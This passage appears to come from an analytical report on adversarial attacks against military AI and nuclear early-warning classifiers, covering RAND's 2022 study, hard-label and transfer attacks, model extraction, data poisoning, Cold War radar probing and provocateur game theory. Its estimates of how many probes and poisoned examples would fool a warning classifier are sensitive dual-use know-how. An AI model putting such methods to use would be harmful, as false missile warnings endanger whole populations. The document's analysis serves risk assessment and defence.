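RAND's *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed public study of how such attacks would work in a war. In its scenario, set in the near future, American forces are searching for a valuable asset that the enemy wants to keep hidden. The Americans have aerial cameras, radar that produces images of the ground, and intercepted communications. Classifiers examine all three, another program combines the results, and people check every positive detection.

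The RAND team assumed that the enemy would have to act through the physical world, for instance with paint, stickers or reflectors. An enemy already inside the American network could alter the data directly, but could also do more destructive things. In many of the experiments, the researchers made the attack easier by altering data digitally or giving the attacker complete knowledge of the classifier. An attack that failed even under those conditions would probably fail in war.

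They first measured how much knowing the classifier helps an attacker. They trained a classifier on small pictures of ten kinds of everyday object, which it identified correctly 73% of the time, and attacked it with the method introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues. An attacker without access to the classifier had to build a substitute and hope that the same changes would fool both.

| What the attacker knows | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
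|---|---|
| Everything about the classifier | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Secrecy made surprisingly little difference here. The researchers caution that the classifier and the pictures were very simple, and a substitute for a missile-warning classifier would be much harder to build because the training data are secret and rare. (An attacker might also learn about the classifier by provoking the real system and watching its reactions.)

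In the next test, the researchers drove a Jeep around a remote desert property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They designed colourful patches to fool three detection models, with complete knowledge of how the models worked. When they added the patches to images digitally, detection rates fell to nearly zero. Printed patches on the real Jeep worked much less well. They sometimes caused errors at low altitude, such as detecting one Jeep as two objects, but stopped working above about 30 metres because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

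The researchers estimated that a patch might have to be the size of a football field to work at the distances from which military aircraft operate. Even a patch that worked in 99% of video frames would fail about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second, which would be enough to track the vehicle. The same arithmetic would help someone trying to fake a vehicle, because a pattern that worked in only 1% of frames would produce a false detection about every 3.3 seconds, although a program that followed objects over time should ignore most of these.

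For radar images, the team simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that send radar energy straight back and appear as bright spots. Putting a simulated reflector on each vehicle reduced the detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32 out of 100, and retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought it back to 56. Reflectors scattered at random in the scene had no measurable effect. This suggests that the detector did not often mistake a lone bright spot for a vehicle, so a radar decoy probably needs to look more like a real vehicle.

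The researchers also considered transmitters that add false information to a radar image. These could fool both the classifier and a human analyst, so an enemy who had one would have no reason to use a signal that fooled only the classifier. Likewise, someone who can send a warning system a convincing false radar echo does not need an adversarial example.

In tests on a program that identified speakers, simple distortions caused more errors than an adversarial attack. The program was right 82% of the time on normal recordings. The adversarial attack reduced this to 70%, static to 56%, and a slightly lower sampling rate to 32%. When researchers sent adversarial clips by radio, static drowned them out. The comparison is a little unfair to the adversarial attack, which was designed for transcription rather than identifying speakers.

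The team thought a combination of sensors would usually catch the deception, since a printed patch does not affect radar. But they also described the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. It had lidar, radar and a camera, but its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in under six seconds and discarded the earlier observations each time. Several sensors can fail together on the same unusual event, so a simple majority vote may not be enough.

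RAND mainly concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. This is well supported for 2022, but the study did not test false positives. The researchers recognised that an enemy might use decoys to overwhelm analysts with false detections, and left this for future work. Some of the obstacles they found, such as the difficulty of controlling the camera's distance and angle, would also hinder someone trying to make a classifier detect an object that isn't there. But a false alarm may need to last only a few minutes, whereas an asset has to stay hidden for as long as anyone is looking.

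More recent work supports RAND's doubts about laboratory results but does not rule out physical attacks. RAND could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the researchers had chosen favourable examples. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that tests of specially shaped objects against lidar were also hard to reproduce, because researchers used different equipment and methods. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues built a common framework for such tests and transferred simulated attacks to a real lidar.

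### A missile plume seen from orbit

Printed patterns are almost irrelevant to a satellite that detects missile launches. The patches on the Jeep failed at a height of about 30 metres, and many warning satellites orbit at about 36,000 kilometres. From there a rocket plume is little more than a bright spot that changes in brightness, moves and goes out. It has no visible surface to put a pattern on, and the classifier has far fewer independent inputs than one used on photographs.

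Unlike lidar, an infrared satellite sends out no pulses, so an attacker trying to spoof it would have no timing to match. But the satellite locates a launch by the direction of its light, so a false source would have to be in roughly the right place. It would also have to change as a rocket's exhaust does. A third party would therefore probably need to operate inside or near the country it wanted to blame, and at many sites to imitate a large attack.

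The remaining option is to use a real source of heat or light. As the sunlit clouds of 1983 showed, a source can sometimes deceive the system by resembling a rocket only in the few properties the system measures, even if a person would not mistake it for one. This is probably the main way an adversarial example could matter here, because someone who understood the classifier might find a cheaper or less obvious source than a rocket. Creating that source would still be much harder than changing pixels, and the attacker could not easily rehearse the deception without being seen.

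### A radar track that obeys ballistics

Like lidar, a warning radar sends out pulses and detects their echoes, so a false echo at the right moment can indicate an object that does not exist. The radar stays in one place, so an attacker would not have to track it. But faking a missile track would take more than a single echo. The attacker would have to make the false missile appear to cross the sky as well as change its distance for as long as the radar observed it.

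Gravity makes a missile track harder to fake. Once a missile's engine has stopped and it has left the atmosphere, six numbers determine the rest of its path until it re-enters, three for its position and three for its velocity at any one moment. An attacker who fakes a hundred radar measurements must therefore make them all fit the same six numbers, within the radar's margin of error. A program that checks the whole track can reject one that doesn't fit.

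The software in self-driving cars seems to be much less strict about whether new readings fit earlier ones. Zhang, Panse and colleagues tested a program that used four successive lidar frames. Their attack hid a car about 90% of the time when it affected all four frames, but only about 15% of the time when the latest frame was clean and the other three were still false. The program relied mainly on the latest frame. A missile tracker built this way would be easier to fool with a brief false signal, but there is no good reason to build one like that when the laws of motion are well known.

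Decoys carry over to missile warning better than the other two methods because a real rocket passes the ballistic test automatically. An attacker inside the warning computers, where the false attack of November 1979 began, could also pass the test more easily, because simulation software can calculate a realistic path for every false missile. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) makes the more general point that an ordinary cyberattack on an AI system is often more practical than a mathematical one for someone who already has access.

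### Air defence and other short-range systems

The civilian experiments apply more directly to weapons that defend a ship, a base or a convoy. Their cameras and radars observe objects at much shorter distances, so a camera may capture enough detail for a printed pattern to have an effect. The opponent also often controls the scene in contested territory. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay for a NATO research centre, Alhajjar (2022) argues that militaries want to use AI in the very places where an enemy has the most time and ability to prepare such attacks. One of his examples is an autonomous weapon that mistakes friendly vehicles for enemy ones.

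Even there, an attacker would usually have to design the pattern without access to the classifier, and most of the patterns that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars failed. Flying a cheap drone towards the base would set off its defences more reliably, because the classifier would be correctly reporting a real drone.

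## What can peacetime probing reveal about a warning system?

Anyone planning to deceive a warning system would want to know what signals it will accept as real. One way to find out is *probing*, which means provoking the system repeatedly in peacetime and watching how it reacts. The United States and the Soviet Union probed each other's warning systems for decades.

### Flights along the Soviet border

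By 1947 American aircraft known as ferrets were flying near Soviet territory to record Soviet radar signals. Ferrets could only record radars that were switched on, so their crews often flew provocatively, according to The Space Review's *Robotic ravens*. They headed straight for the border and turned away at the last minute, or flew with other aircraft as if about to do something warlike. Time magazine called the practice a kind of airborne "chicken" that both sides played.

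Peterson's *Maybe You Had to Be There*, a declassified history from the US National Security Agency (NSA), counts thirteen American reconnaissance aircraft shot down by Soviet forces between 1950 and 1964. In the first case, Soviet pilots mistook a navy patrol plane over the Baltic for a B-29 bomber. The Air Force halted one group of flights after a loss in 1958, but resumed them because the results seemed worth the risk. In their first six months in Europe, two of its aircraft had flown 97 missions and collected 1,535 hours of intercepted signals.

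The side being probed could also refuse to react. Electronics (1964), a trade magazine, reported that Soviet forces typically held back their transmissions until the last minute, so an aircraft might have to enter Soviet airspace to detect their tracking radars. Satellites could pick up signals more safely, but they passed overhead on a predictable timetable, so operators could switch off their radars until the satellites had gone.

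In July 1964 the CIA considered combining the two methods by flying a very fast spy plane across the Soviet Union to provoke the air defences while three satellites recorded the radars. Nobody flew the mission. The Space Review points out that the flight could have led to nuclear war if the Soviets had mistaken the aircraft for a bomber on a sneak attack, in which case the war would have been inadvertent.

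### The CIA's ghost aircraft

Ferrets could locate a radar and measure its power, but they couldn't show how small an object its crew would notice. The CIA needed to know this because it was developing the Oxcart, the spy plane in the 1964 proposal, which it hoped Soviet radars would not detect. Project Palladium was meant to find out. Eugene Poteat, the engineer who ran the project, described it in a secret CIA journal in 1998 and retold it for an engineering magazine after the agency declassified the article.

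Poteat's *Engineering in the CIA* explains that the equipment received a radar's signal and sent it back after a delay. Changing the delay smoothly made a ghost aircraft appear to move across the screen. The team could also make the ghost look any size, and the smallest one the radar's operators noticed measured both the radar's sensitivity and the operators' skill.

Finding out what the Soviets had noticed was harder. The team looked for reactions that might reveal this, and found that it could listen to certain communication links on which Soviet crews reported what they were tracking. Every operation therefore had a CIA group to create the ghost and an NSA group to listen.

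The Americans sometimes used real aircraft to test Soviet radar. *Scientific and Technical Intelligence*, a memoir by Poteat (2014), describes an American plane over the Sea of Japan that suddenly dropped 5,000 feet and climbed back. A listening station confirmed that the Soviets had reported the change, which settled whether their new Tall King radar could measure height.

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the team worked from a destroyer off the Cuban coast to create a ghost that looked like an American fighter about to fly over the island. A submarine was to surface in Havana Bay and release balloons carrying metal spheres of different sizes into the ghost's path. The team expected the crew of an anti-aircraft missile battery to switch on their radar and report the spheres they could see.

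Cuban fighters took off to intercept the intruder, and the team kept the ghost aircraft just ahead of them. When a Cuban pilot radioed that he had the plane in sight and was about to shoot it down, the engineer at the controls switched the ghost off.

Here, unlike in the hoaxes of 2008 and 2016, someone fed a false signal to a military sensor, and armed aircraft took off in response. The pilot even said he could see the aircraft, which did not exist, so a human observer who has been told what to look for may provide only weak confirmation. Poteat tells the story from memory, so the details deserve some caution. The operation was also risky, because Cuban fighters had fired on a Liberian-registered freighter the day before, and the team expected that they would not hesitate to attack an American ship.

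Poteat's group concluded that Soviet radars would detect the Oxcart as soon as it came over the horizon. *Archangel*, the CIA's history of the aircraft, likewise records that by early 1964 officials expected the Tall King radar to be able to identify and track the plane.

In August 1964 the White House wanted Poteat to say whether someone had spoofed American radar as he had spoofed Soviet radars. Two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin had reported torpedo boats that appeared only on radar and sonar. He asked about the weather and the boats' movements, but got no answers. After about an hour he said he would have to take the operator's word that the boats were real. The next morning's newspapers reported that President Johnson had authorised the bombing of North Vietnam. Poteat later learned that there had been thunderstorms and rough seas, and that the blips had never formed steady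 tracks. He concluded that no boats had attacked that night. Nobody had caused the false alarm on purpose, but even a specialist in false radar targets couldn't tell from fragments of a log whether it was a deception.

### Learning from a classifier's answers

Machine-learning researchers study a similar problem called a *black-box attack*, in which the attacker sees a classifier's outputs but not its inner workings. The attacker can avoid querying the classifier by designing an adversarial example against a *substitute* classifier, a method called *transfer*. Transfer worked well in RAND's test on small pictures, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that it becomes much less reliable when the two classifiers have different designs or learned from different kinds of data. Training several substitutes can make transfer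 more reliable.

An attacker who can see a classifier's exact outputs may be able to copy it instead. The logistic classifier from the previous section has 41 unknown numbers, a weight for each of its 40 inputs and a constant that sets the baseline. The attacker can convert each published probability *p* into a score, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which gives one equation in those unknowns. In principle, 41 well-chosen queries are enough to recover the classifier. Deep networks have far more unknowns and no such simple solution, so a copy of one is usually approximate.

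An attacker can also use a classifier's answers to learn about its training data. Wendt describes "theft" attacks that reconstruct a typical example of each category or test whether a particular item was included. Against a missile classifier, such an attack might reveal which foreign launches a government had observed.

The *hard-label* attack is the most relevant to warning systems. The attacker learns only the classifier's final category, such as "attack" or "harmless". The attacker starts with a harmless input and changes it in some direction until the category flips, which locates one point on the decision boundary. The attacker then adjusts the direction to find a smaller change that also flips the category. The search is slow because, as *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains, the category usually changes only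 near the boundary.

Guessing at random would be hopeless for an image. Liu and colleagues derive a formula for how many random directions an attacker would have to try for an even chance that one has an alignment of at least 0.1 with the right direction, where 1 is perfect. With the most favourable value of the formula's unknown constant, the number is about 0.69 × e^(0.01*d*), where *d* is the number of inputs. That is about 15,000 for 1,000 inputs and about 15 trillion for the 3,072 inputs of a tiny colour picture.

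Practical methods do much better because they change groups of neighbouring pixels together and don't need to get every pixel right. The method in *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) succeeded more often than five rival methods at every limit tested: 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 questions. Some attacks are now designed to work with fewer than 100 questions, at least when any wrong answer is enough.

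To induce a false alarm, an attacker must make the classifier give a particular wrong answer. Yuan and colleagues measured how hard it is to find a direction in which changing a picture, by any amount, makes a classifier put it in a chosen category. They used 5,000 harmless pictures from each of three collections.

| Number of categories | Directions that worked, starting from an unrelated picture | Directions that worked, starting from a real example of the chosen category |
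|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 39% |
| 100 | 4% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |

With 1,000 categories, an attacker would try about 190 directions on average before one worked, but only about 10 with a real example. A warning classifier may have only a few categories, which should make the chosen one easier to reach. States that have missiles have an advantage because they can get real examples by measuring their own launches in detail. A group without missiles would have to work from published data or simulations.

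*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) describes combining these methods, using substitute classifiers to suggest promising directions and the real classifier's answers to correct them. A patient military opponent would probably do something similar, working mostly in private on a substitute and testing the real system only a few times.

### What changes when each question is a physical event

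A researcher can send 5,000 queries to an online classifier in an afternoon. Probing a warning system is much slower, because each query might be a flight, a rocket launch or a burst of false signals. At one a day, 5,000 queries would take almost 14 years. The other side would also record many of the probes and might respond by shooting.

The response to a probe is also harder to interpret, because an outsider doesn't see the classifier's output, only what follows from it, such as fighters taking off, a radar changing its behaviour or an increase in radio traffic. These reactions may come late or have another cause. If nothing happens, the classifier may have rejected the event, or it may have raised an alarm that the crew dismissed. Nuclear warning systems are especially difficult to probe because so much of the response happens out of sight. An outsider would have had little chance of detecting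 most of the routine conferences that American command posts held in 1979 and 1980.

Suppose a system raises an alarm when a single property, such as the apparent size of an object, passes a threshold somewhere between 0 and 1,000. An opponent tries 500. If the system doesn't react, the threshold must be higher, so the opponent tries 750 next. Each reliable yes-or-no answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers reduce it by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to about a thousandth of its original size.

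Now suppose that the opponent misreads some of the reactions. Information theory gives the value of each answer, in bits, as

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of readings that are wrong. Locating the threshold to a thousandth takes about 10 bits. If 30% of the readings are wrong, each answer is worth about 0.12 bits, and the opponent needs at least about 84 of them.

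| Share of readings that are wrong | Information per answer | Fewest answers needed | Time at one a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 10 | 10 weeks |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 19 | 19 weeks |
| 30% | 0.12 bits | 84 | About 1.6 years |
| 40% | 0.03 bits | 344 | About 6.6 years |

These are theoretical minimums that assume an ideal strategy and independent errors. A simpler strategy is to repeat each of the ten tests about 30 times and take the majority answer. If 30% of readings are wrong, those roughly 300 tests would give a 90% chance of getting all ten steps right. If 50% are wrong, no number of tests is enough, because the reactions are no better than coin tosses.

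Palladium succeeded partly because the NSA's linguists could hear what Soviet radar crews reported as they tracked the ghost aircraft, so they did not have to guess from the movements of real aircraft. An opponent with such access might need only a few dozen tests. Usually only a state can intercept communications this well, and modern encryption has made it harder.

An opponent needs many more tests when the classifier has more inputs. For a simple weighted-sum classifier with 40 inputs, 40 numbers fix the decision boundary. Measuring each to a thousandth would take at least 400 error-free answers, or about 3,400 if 30% were wrong. At one test a week, 3,400 would take 65 years. If the boundary is curved and the opponent knows nothing about its shape, the number of tests can grow much faster with the number of inputs. Trying every combination of ten values per input takes 100 tests for two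 inputs and a million for six.

The classifier would also change during such a long period of probing. Northrop Grumman planned to keep adding new foreign weapons to the training data of its missile-track filter, and each retraining could move its decision boundary. The opponent might not know about a retraining, and would then be mixing answers from two different classifiers.

These figures overstate the difficulty in one way, because an opponent who wants to cause an alarm doesn't need a complete map, only one event comfortably above the threshold. Locating a single threshold to within a tenth of its range takes only about 28 answers, even if 30% are wrong, and knowledge of real missiles might give a good first guess. The simplest experiment is to try the fake. But if it works, the rehearsal has already caused a false alarm, with the dangers that involves, and has given the other side a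 recording of the trick to study.

Probing is therefore a much more practical way to learn about air defences than about nuclear warning. Air defence crews react to intruders all the time, often in public, and a mistaken reaction is less likely to start a war. Palladium's targets were air defence radars.

### Harmless repetition and poisoned data

Probing also changes the system being probed. If a crew sees the same suspicious pattern month after month and nothing follows, it will reasonably come to treat the pattern as harmless. Suppose the crew initially puts the chance that the pattern means an attack at 10%, and weights that estimate as if it came from ten past cases, one of them real. After 30 harmless repetitions, it has one real case in 40, and the estimate has fallen to 2.5%. This calculation is sound only if the events are a fair sample, which they aren't if an opponent chose them.

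Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley, who taught at the US National Defense University, warn in War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* that operators are likely to hesitate to declare an emergency if an enemy has already misled them with false alarms it secretly caused. The best-known historical example involves armies rather than radars. Egypt repeatedly moved troops up to the Suez Canal in 1973, and in May Israel responded with a costly mobilisation for an attack that did not come. When Egyptian troops gathered again before attacking in October, Israeli intelligence judged that they were probably on exercise.

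If analysts correctly label a series of staged events as harmless and engineers retrain a learned classifier on them, the classifier too may learn to reject anything similar, including the start of a real attack.

This kind of conditioning mainly helps someone who wants to hide an attack. It usually hinders someone planning a false alarm, because a system that has learned to ignore a pattern will also ignore a fake version of it. But a government that discovers it has been overlooking something may overcorrect. After a Chinese balloon crossed North America in early 2023, NORAD's commander, General Glen VanHerck, said the command had adjusted radar filters that normally remove slow objects. Within days, American fighters shot down three more objects, which President Biden later said were most likely connected to companies, hobbyists or researchers. There is no evidence that China intended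 this, but the episode shows how an intrusion can lead a defender to lower a threshold and then act on harmless objects.

*Data poisoning* is a more direct way of changing a classifier. In an experiment that Wendt describes, researchers added a small yellow rectangle to some pictures of stop signs and labelled those pictures as speed limit signs. The classifier trained on them was very likely to misread any stop sign with a yellow rectangle. An equivalent attack on a warning system would train it to report a missile whenever a harmless event had some rare feature, and the attacker could choose when to produce that feature. Ordinary testing would probably miss this, because the feature would rarely appear in the test data.

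The attacker in that experiment controlled the labels. An outside power can stage events for a warning satellite to record, but the other country's analysts label them, so planting a false label would probably take an insider or access to a contractor's computers. Even without either, a rival has some influence over the training data. Its missile tests are among the few real launches available for training, and it can choose how they look. It might also plant false intelligence about a new weapon, which could end up in the simulations that engineers use to train the classifier.

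Such tampering is more effective because real launches are rare. If only about 83 in 100,000 recorded tracks are real launches, eight false examples would make up almost a tenth of the launch examples but a negligible share of the harmless tracks. No government has publicly reported that anyone poisoned a warning classifier.

### Drones, balloons and aircraft since 2021

Officials often describe recent intrusions in Europe and around Taiwan as tests. On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and Polish and Dutch fighters shot some of them down. Many were Gerberas, cheap decoys that Russia launches at Ukraine alongside armed drones to draw fire. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said none had carried explosives, which suggested to him that Russia had tried to test NATO without starting a war. Russia's defence ministry said it had not planned to hit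 targets in Poland, and Belarus's army blamed electronic jamming for sending drones off course. NATO's top commander said soon afterwards that he did not yet know whether the intrusion was intentional.

Sikorski's reading is plausible, because so many drones are unlikely to have strayed that far by accident. But he inferred Russia's purpose from the number and type of drones. Whatever Russia intended, it could learn how quickly allied fighters took off, which radars were active and what NATO was prepared to shoot at. None of this would reveal much about a learned classifier, since pilots and commanders made the decisions visible from outside.

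Ten days later, three Russian MiG-31 fighters spent about 12 minutes in Estonian airspace, according to Estonia. Russia denied that they had entered it. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said that President Putin was testing the West's resolve, which is a claim about politics rather than sensors. The balloons from Belarus that repeatedly closed Vilnius airport in October 2025 were carrying smuggled cigarettes, but Lithuania's government called them a hybrid attack and blamed Belarus for allowing them. Even smuggling flights can inform an opponent, because anyone could see how Lithuania reacted each time.

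The flights around Taiwan come closest to regular probing because there are so many of them. In 2024, Taiwan counted more than 3,000 Chinese military aircraft in its air defence identification zone, the area in which it monitors approaching aircraft, which extends well beyond its own airspace. Taiwanese officials say the flights are meant mainly to intimidate the island and wear out its forces. When Chinese balloons crossed the island before the election of January 2024, the defence ministry accused China of psychological warfare and of endangering aircraft.

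The flights have changed how Taiwan reacts. In March 2021 its deputy defence minister said that the air force no longer sent up fighters every time, and often tracked the intruders with ground-based missile units instead. This saved fuel and wear on the aircraft. It also gave China fewer fighter responses to observe, though Chinese aircraft could now listen for the missile units' radars.

Chinese and Russian forces almost certainly record radar signals on such flights, as the ferrets did. Showing that they were also mapping an automated classifier would take better evidence, such as captured instructions or a series of flights that changed one property at a time, like the spheres at Havana. Nobody has published such evidence. If it exists, it might stay secret for a long time, since the CIA kept Palladium secret for more than 30 years.

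## Who would gain from a false warning, and could they be identified?

It is hard to see what a rival would gain by faking a full-scale attack of its own, since this would invite a real strike against it. Malis (2025), in *Collusion Among Adversaries*, describes a more general "puzzle of provocation": why would one side let itself be goaded into attacking if the other side gains from it?

A rival that causes a false alarm therefore probably wants something less than a strike. It might want to make the other side slower to believe in a real attack. On 7 December 1941, two American privates in Hawaii saw more than 50 aircraft on their radar, 137 miles away. They found nothing wrong with the equipment and reported the sighting, but headquarters told them the aircraft were friendly bombers, according to War on the Rocks. The attack on Pearl Harbor began within minutes. Japan had not caused false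 sightings beforehand, but a few of them would have made headquarters even readier to assume the aircraft were friendly.

Repeated false alarms may also lead engineers to make the equipment harder to trigger. The same article describes how an emphasis on eliminating false alarms can cause systems for detecting nuclear explosions to miss more real events, because the software requires several sensors to agree. Insiders call this problem "the silent sensor syndrome". If three sensors each independently detect 90% of explosions, a system that reports a detection by any one of them will catch 99.9%, while a system that requires all three will catch 73%. The article attributes the problem to contractors, not foreign deception, but a rival planning a real attack would still benefit from it.

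In conventional war, attackers also use false targets to waste the defender's ammunition and tire out its crews, as Russia does with Gerbera decoys over Ukraine. This motive barely applies to nuclear warning, because a false alarm uses up interceptors only if the warned country has missile defences and fires them.

A rival might also want to learn how the other side reacts, as the CIA did with its ghost aircraft. But a rival that had broken into the warning computers would have good reason to stay hidden. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, adversaries have incentives to penetrate nuclear command systems, for intelligence in peacetime and to attack the other side's weapons in wartime. Breaking in is enormously difficult, and setting off an alarm would probably make the other side search its computers, so the intruder would be risking its access for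 a brief scare.

Finally, a rival might want the other side to attack it, at least on a small scale, so that it can claim to be defending itself. In 1870 the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck edited a telegram about his king's meeting with the French ambassador to make it sound insulting, and France declared war within a week. Malis uses this example and argues that a hawkish leader finds it easier to stay in office when people at home believe the enemy is dangerous. If the leader sends the enemy a hostile message, the enemy prepares for war, and its preparations seem to prove the leader right. The enemy also gains, because it would do better in a war it had prepared for. Malis also cites the South Korean martial law crisis of 2024, quoting a phrase about provoking a North Korean attack along the disputed sea border.

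A false aircraft on a radar screen could also give a leader a pretext for fighting if it led a nervous crew to open fire. This motive makes sense for a border clash, but it is a poor reason to fake a nuclear attack, because the leader has to survive to use the pretext. The other motives have a similar limit, since each requires the warned country to react a little but not too much, and the rival cannot control how strongly it reacts.

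### What a third party might want

A third party that caused a false warning would not appear to be the attacker, but it would need a reason to want two other countries in conflict. It might hope that two stronger enemies will ruin each other, or that a reluctant patron will join its war. A crisis short of war might also be enough for it.

In December 2001 gunmen attacked India's parliament, and India mobilised for war. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, who had been trying to suppress militant groups, moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian border. Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), blame the attack on militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency, the ISI, though Pakistan denied any part in it. They suggest that such militants inflame the conflict partly because it relieves the pressure on them. If so, the mobilisation alone gave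 the instigators much of what they wanted. A false warning that put two armies on alert for a month could do the same, even if neither government came close to launching anything.

Many local wars have a losing side that might welcome such a diversion. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, cite a count of 61 conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since the data begin in 1946. They note that India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time, and that six outside states are involved in Sudan. They think AI could make such conflicts more likely to draw in great powers by leaving less time for decisions and spreading fabricated information. But they rate the danger from proxy wars and alliances as only "somewhat likely" to grow, and by their count no smaller conflict led to a war between great powers during the Cold War.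 Their argument also concerns escalation in general, and a country can be drawn into a war without a forged warning.

The damage from a nuclear war should deter most governments from trying to start one. A state near the fighting could expect radioactive fallout and refugees. A state farther away would still lose trade, and smoke from burning cities might ruin its harvests. In 1970 China was the obvious suspect for a catalytic plot, but it shared a long border with the Soviet Union, one of the two countries such a plot would have aimed to draw into war.

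The instigator also risks discovery. Suppose a government thinks its plot has a 10% chance of starting a war and a 30% chance of being traced to the government. The plot is worthwhile only if the government wants the war at least three times as much as it fears the punishment. Discovery is more dangerous if the plot fails, because the two nuclear powers are then undamaged, share a grievance against the instigator and have plenty of time to investigate.

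Terrorist groups have less to lose than states but, as Johnson concedes, would struggle to deceive a missile-warning system. A faction inside a capable state, such as an intelligence service pursuing its own policy, might have the state's skills but care less than the government about the state's losses. A government that wanted only a limited crisis might also misjudge how far the crisis would go.

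### When does fear lead to aggression?

The economists Baliga and Sjöström built a mathematical model of how an outsider can push two countries into conflict. Each country chooses between a hawkish action and a peaceful one, without knowing what the other will choose. The hawkish action could be anything from moving troops to starting a war, and it has a cost, *c*, which each country knows only for itself. If one country is hawkish and the other is peaceful, the hawkish country gains an advantage, μ, and the peaceful one suffers a loss, *d*.

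| A country's own choice | If the other side is hawkish | If the other side is peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkish | −*c* | μ − *c* |
| Peaceful | −*d* | 0 |

Suppose a country thinks the other will be hawkish with probability *p*. By choosing the hawkish action instead of the peaceful one, it expects to gain

μ − *c* + (*d* − μ)*p*

It will therefore be hawkish if its cost is no higher than μ + (*d* − μ)*p*. Call this cutoff *x*, and let *F*(*x*) be the probability that a country's cost is at or below *x*. If both countries reason in the same way, each expects the other to be hawkish with probability *F*(*x*), so the cutoff must satisfy

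*x* = μ + (*d* − μ)*F*(*x*)

If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *F*(*x*) = *x*. With μ = 0.2 and *d* = 0.6, the equation becomes *x* = 0.2 + 0.4*x*. The solution is *x* = 1/3, so each country is hawkish one time in three.

Only a country with a cost below 0.2 would be hawkish whatever it expected of its opponent, and that happens 20% of the time. The rest of the hawkishness comes from fear of a hawkish opponent. A 20% chance of facing one raises the cutoff to 0.28, a 28% chance raises it to 0.312, and so on until it settles at one third.

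If a country becomes sure that its opponent will be hawkish, its cutoff rises to 0.6, and it is hawkish 60% of the time. If a deception convinced both countries of this at once, as in Johnson's double-sided attack, the chance of both being hawkish would rise from 11% to 36%.

This happens only because *d* is larger than μ, so that being caught out by an aggressive opponent matters more than exploiting a peaceful one. Economists call the two countries' actions *strategic complements*, meaning that aggression by one makes aggression more attractive to the other. If the numbers are swapped, so that μ = 0.6 and *d* = 0.2, each country is hawkish about 43% of the time. A country that is sure its opponent will be hawkish is then hawkish only 20% of the time, so a false alarm would make it less aggressive.

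Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, had made a similar argument without equations in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960): "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." He found it hard to imagine a false alarm or mischief leading to full-scale war unless both sides saw a great advantage in striking first. In the model, weapons that can survive a surprise attack reduce *d*. If *d* falls from 0.6 to 0.3, even a country sure it faces a hawk will be hawkish only 30% of the time.

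### Adding a provocateur

Baliga and Sjöström then add a provocateur, an extremist with influence in country A. The provocateur knows A's cost and can send a message that both governments hear before they choose. Everyone knows that the provocateur wants A to be hawkish and country B to stay peaceful.

A provocation makes B more hostile, which the provocateur dislikes, so it's worth sending only if it will turn A from peaceful to hawkish. B's government understands this and concludes from a provocation that A is about to be hawkish, so B's cutoff rises to 0.6. A's government now expects B to be hawkish 60% of the time, which raises its own cutoff to 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.44 and turns A hawkish, as B's government predicted.

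With the same numbers as before, the provocateur speaks up only when A's cost is between about 0.34 and 0.44, which is about 10% of the time. Solving the rest of the model gives these results:

| Situation | A is hawkish | B is hawkish | Both are hawkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No provocateur exists | 33% | 33% | 11% |
| The provocateur sends a provocation | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| The provocateur stays silent | 38% | 35% | 13% |
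| Average with a provocateur | 44% | 38% | 18% |

Even silence makes conflict slightly more likely, because B can infer from it that A is not one of the waverers who would have stayed peaceful if left alone. The remaining possibilities for A are more hawkish on average.

According to Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* (2012), the model implies that provocateurs will target leaders who are dovish, but not too dovish, because a hawkish leader needs no provocation and a very dovish one won't respond to it. Baliga says this fits the 1999 fighting at Kargil in Kashmir, when no terrorist attack came first because the ISI knew that Pakistan's army was going to attack anyway. But the absence of a terrorist attack could have many causes.

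Both governments would be better off if both ignored provocations, but neither can count on the other to do so. Every government wants its opponent to be peaceful, so even one that plans to be hawkish has reason to propose calm. Baliga and Sjöström add that a leader who does nothing may look weak at home, and suggest that Jimmy Carter lost the 1980 election partly because he failed to resolve the hostage crisis in Iran.

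A provocateur who doesn't know A's cost takes a bigger risk. If relations are calm, B may turn hawkish while A stays peaceful, which is the result the provocateur least wants. If relations are already tense, both countries are close to acting aggressively, so a provocation is more likely to work. This supports the common view that someone planning a false alarm would wait for a crisis.

The model differs from catalytic war, however. Its provocateur uses talk rather than false sensor data, and what B learns about A from a provocation is true. The provocateur also acts openly and wants B to stay peaceful, whereas the instigator of a catalytic war has to hide and usually wants both countries to fight. The model mainly helps explain when a scare will spread from one country to the other. It doesn't show how easily a government will believe a forgery.

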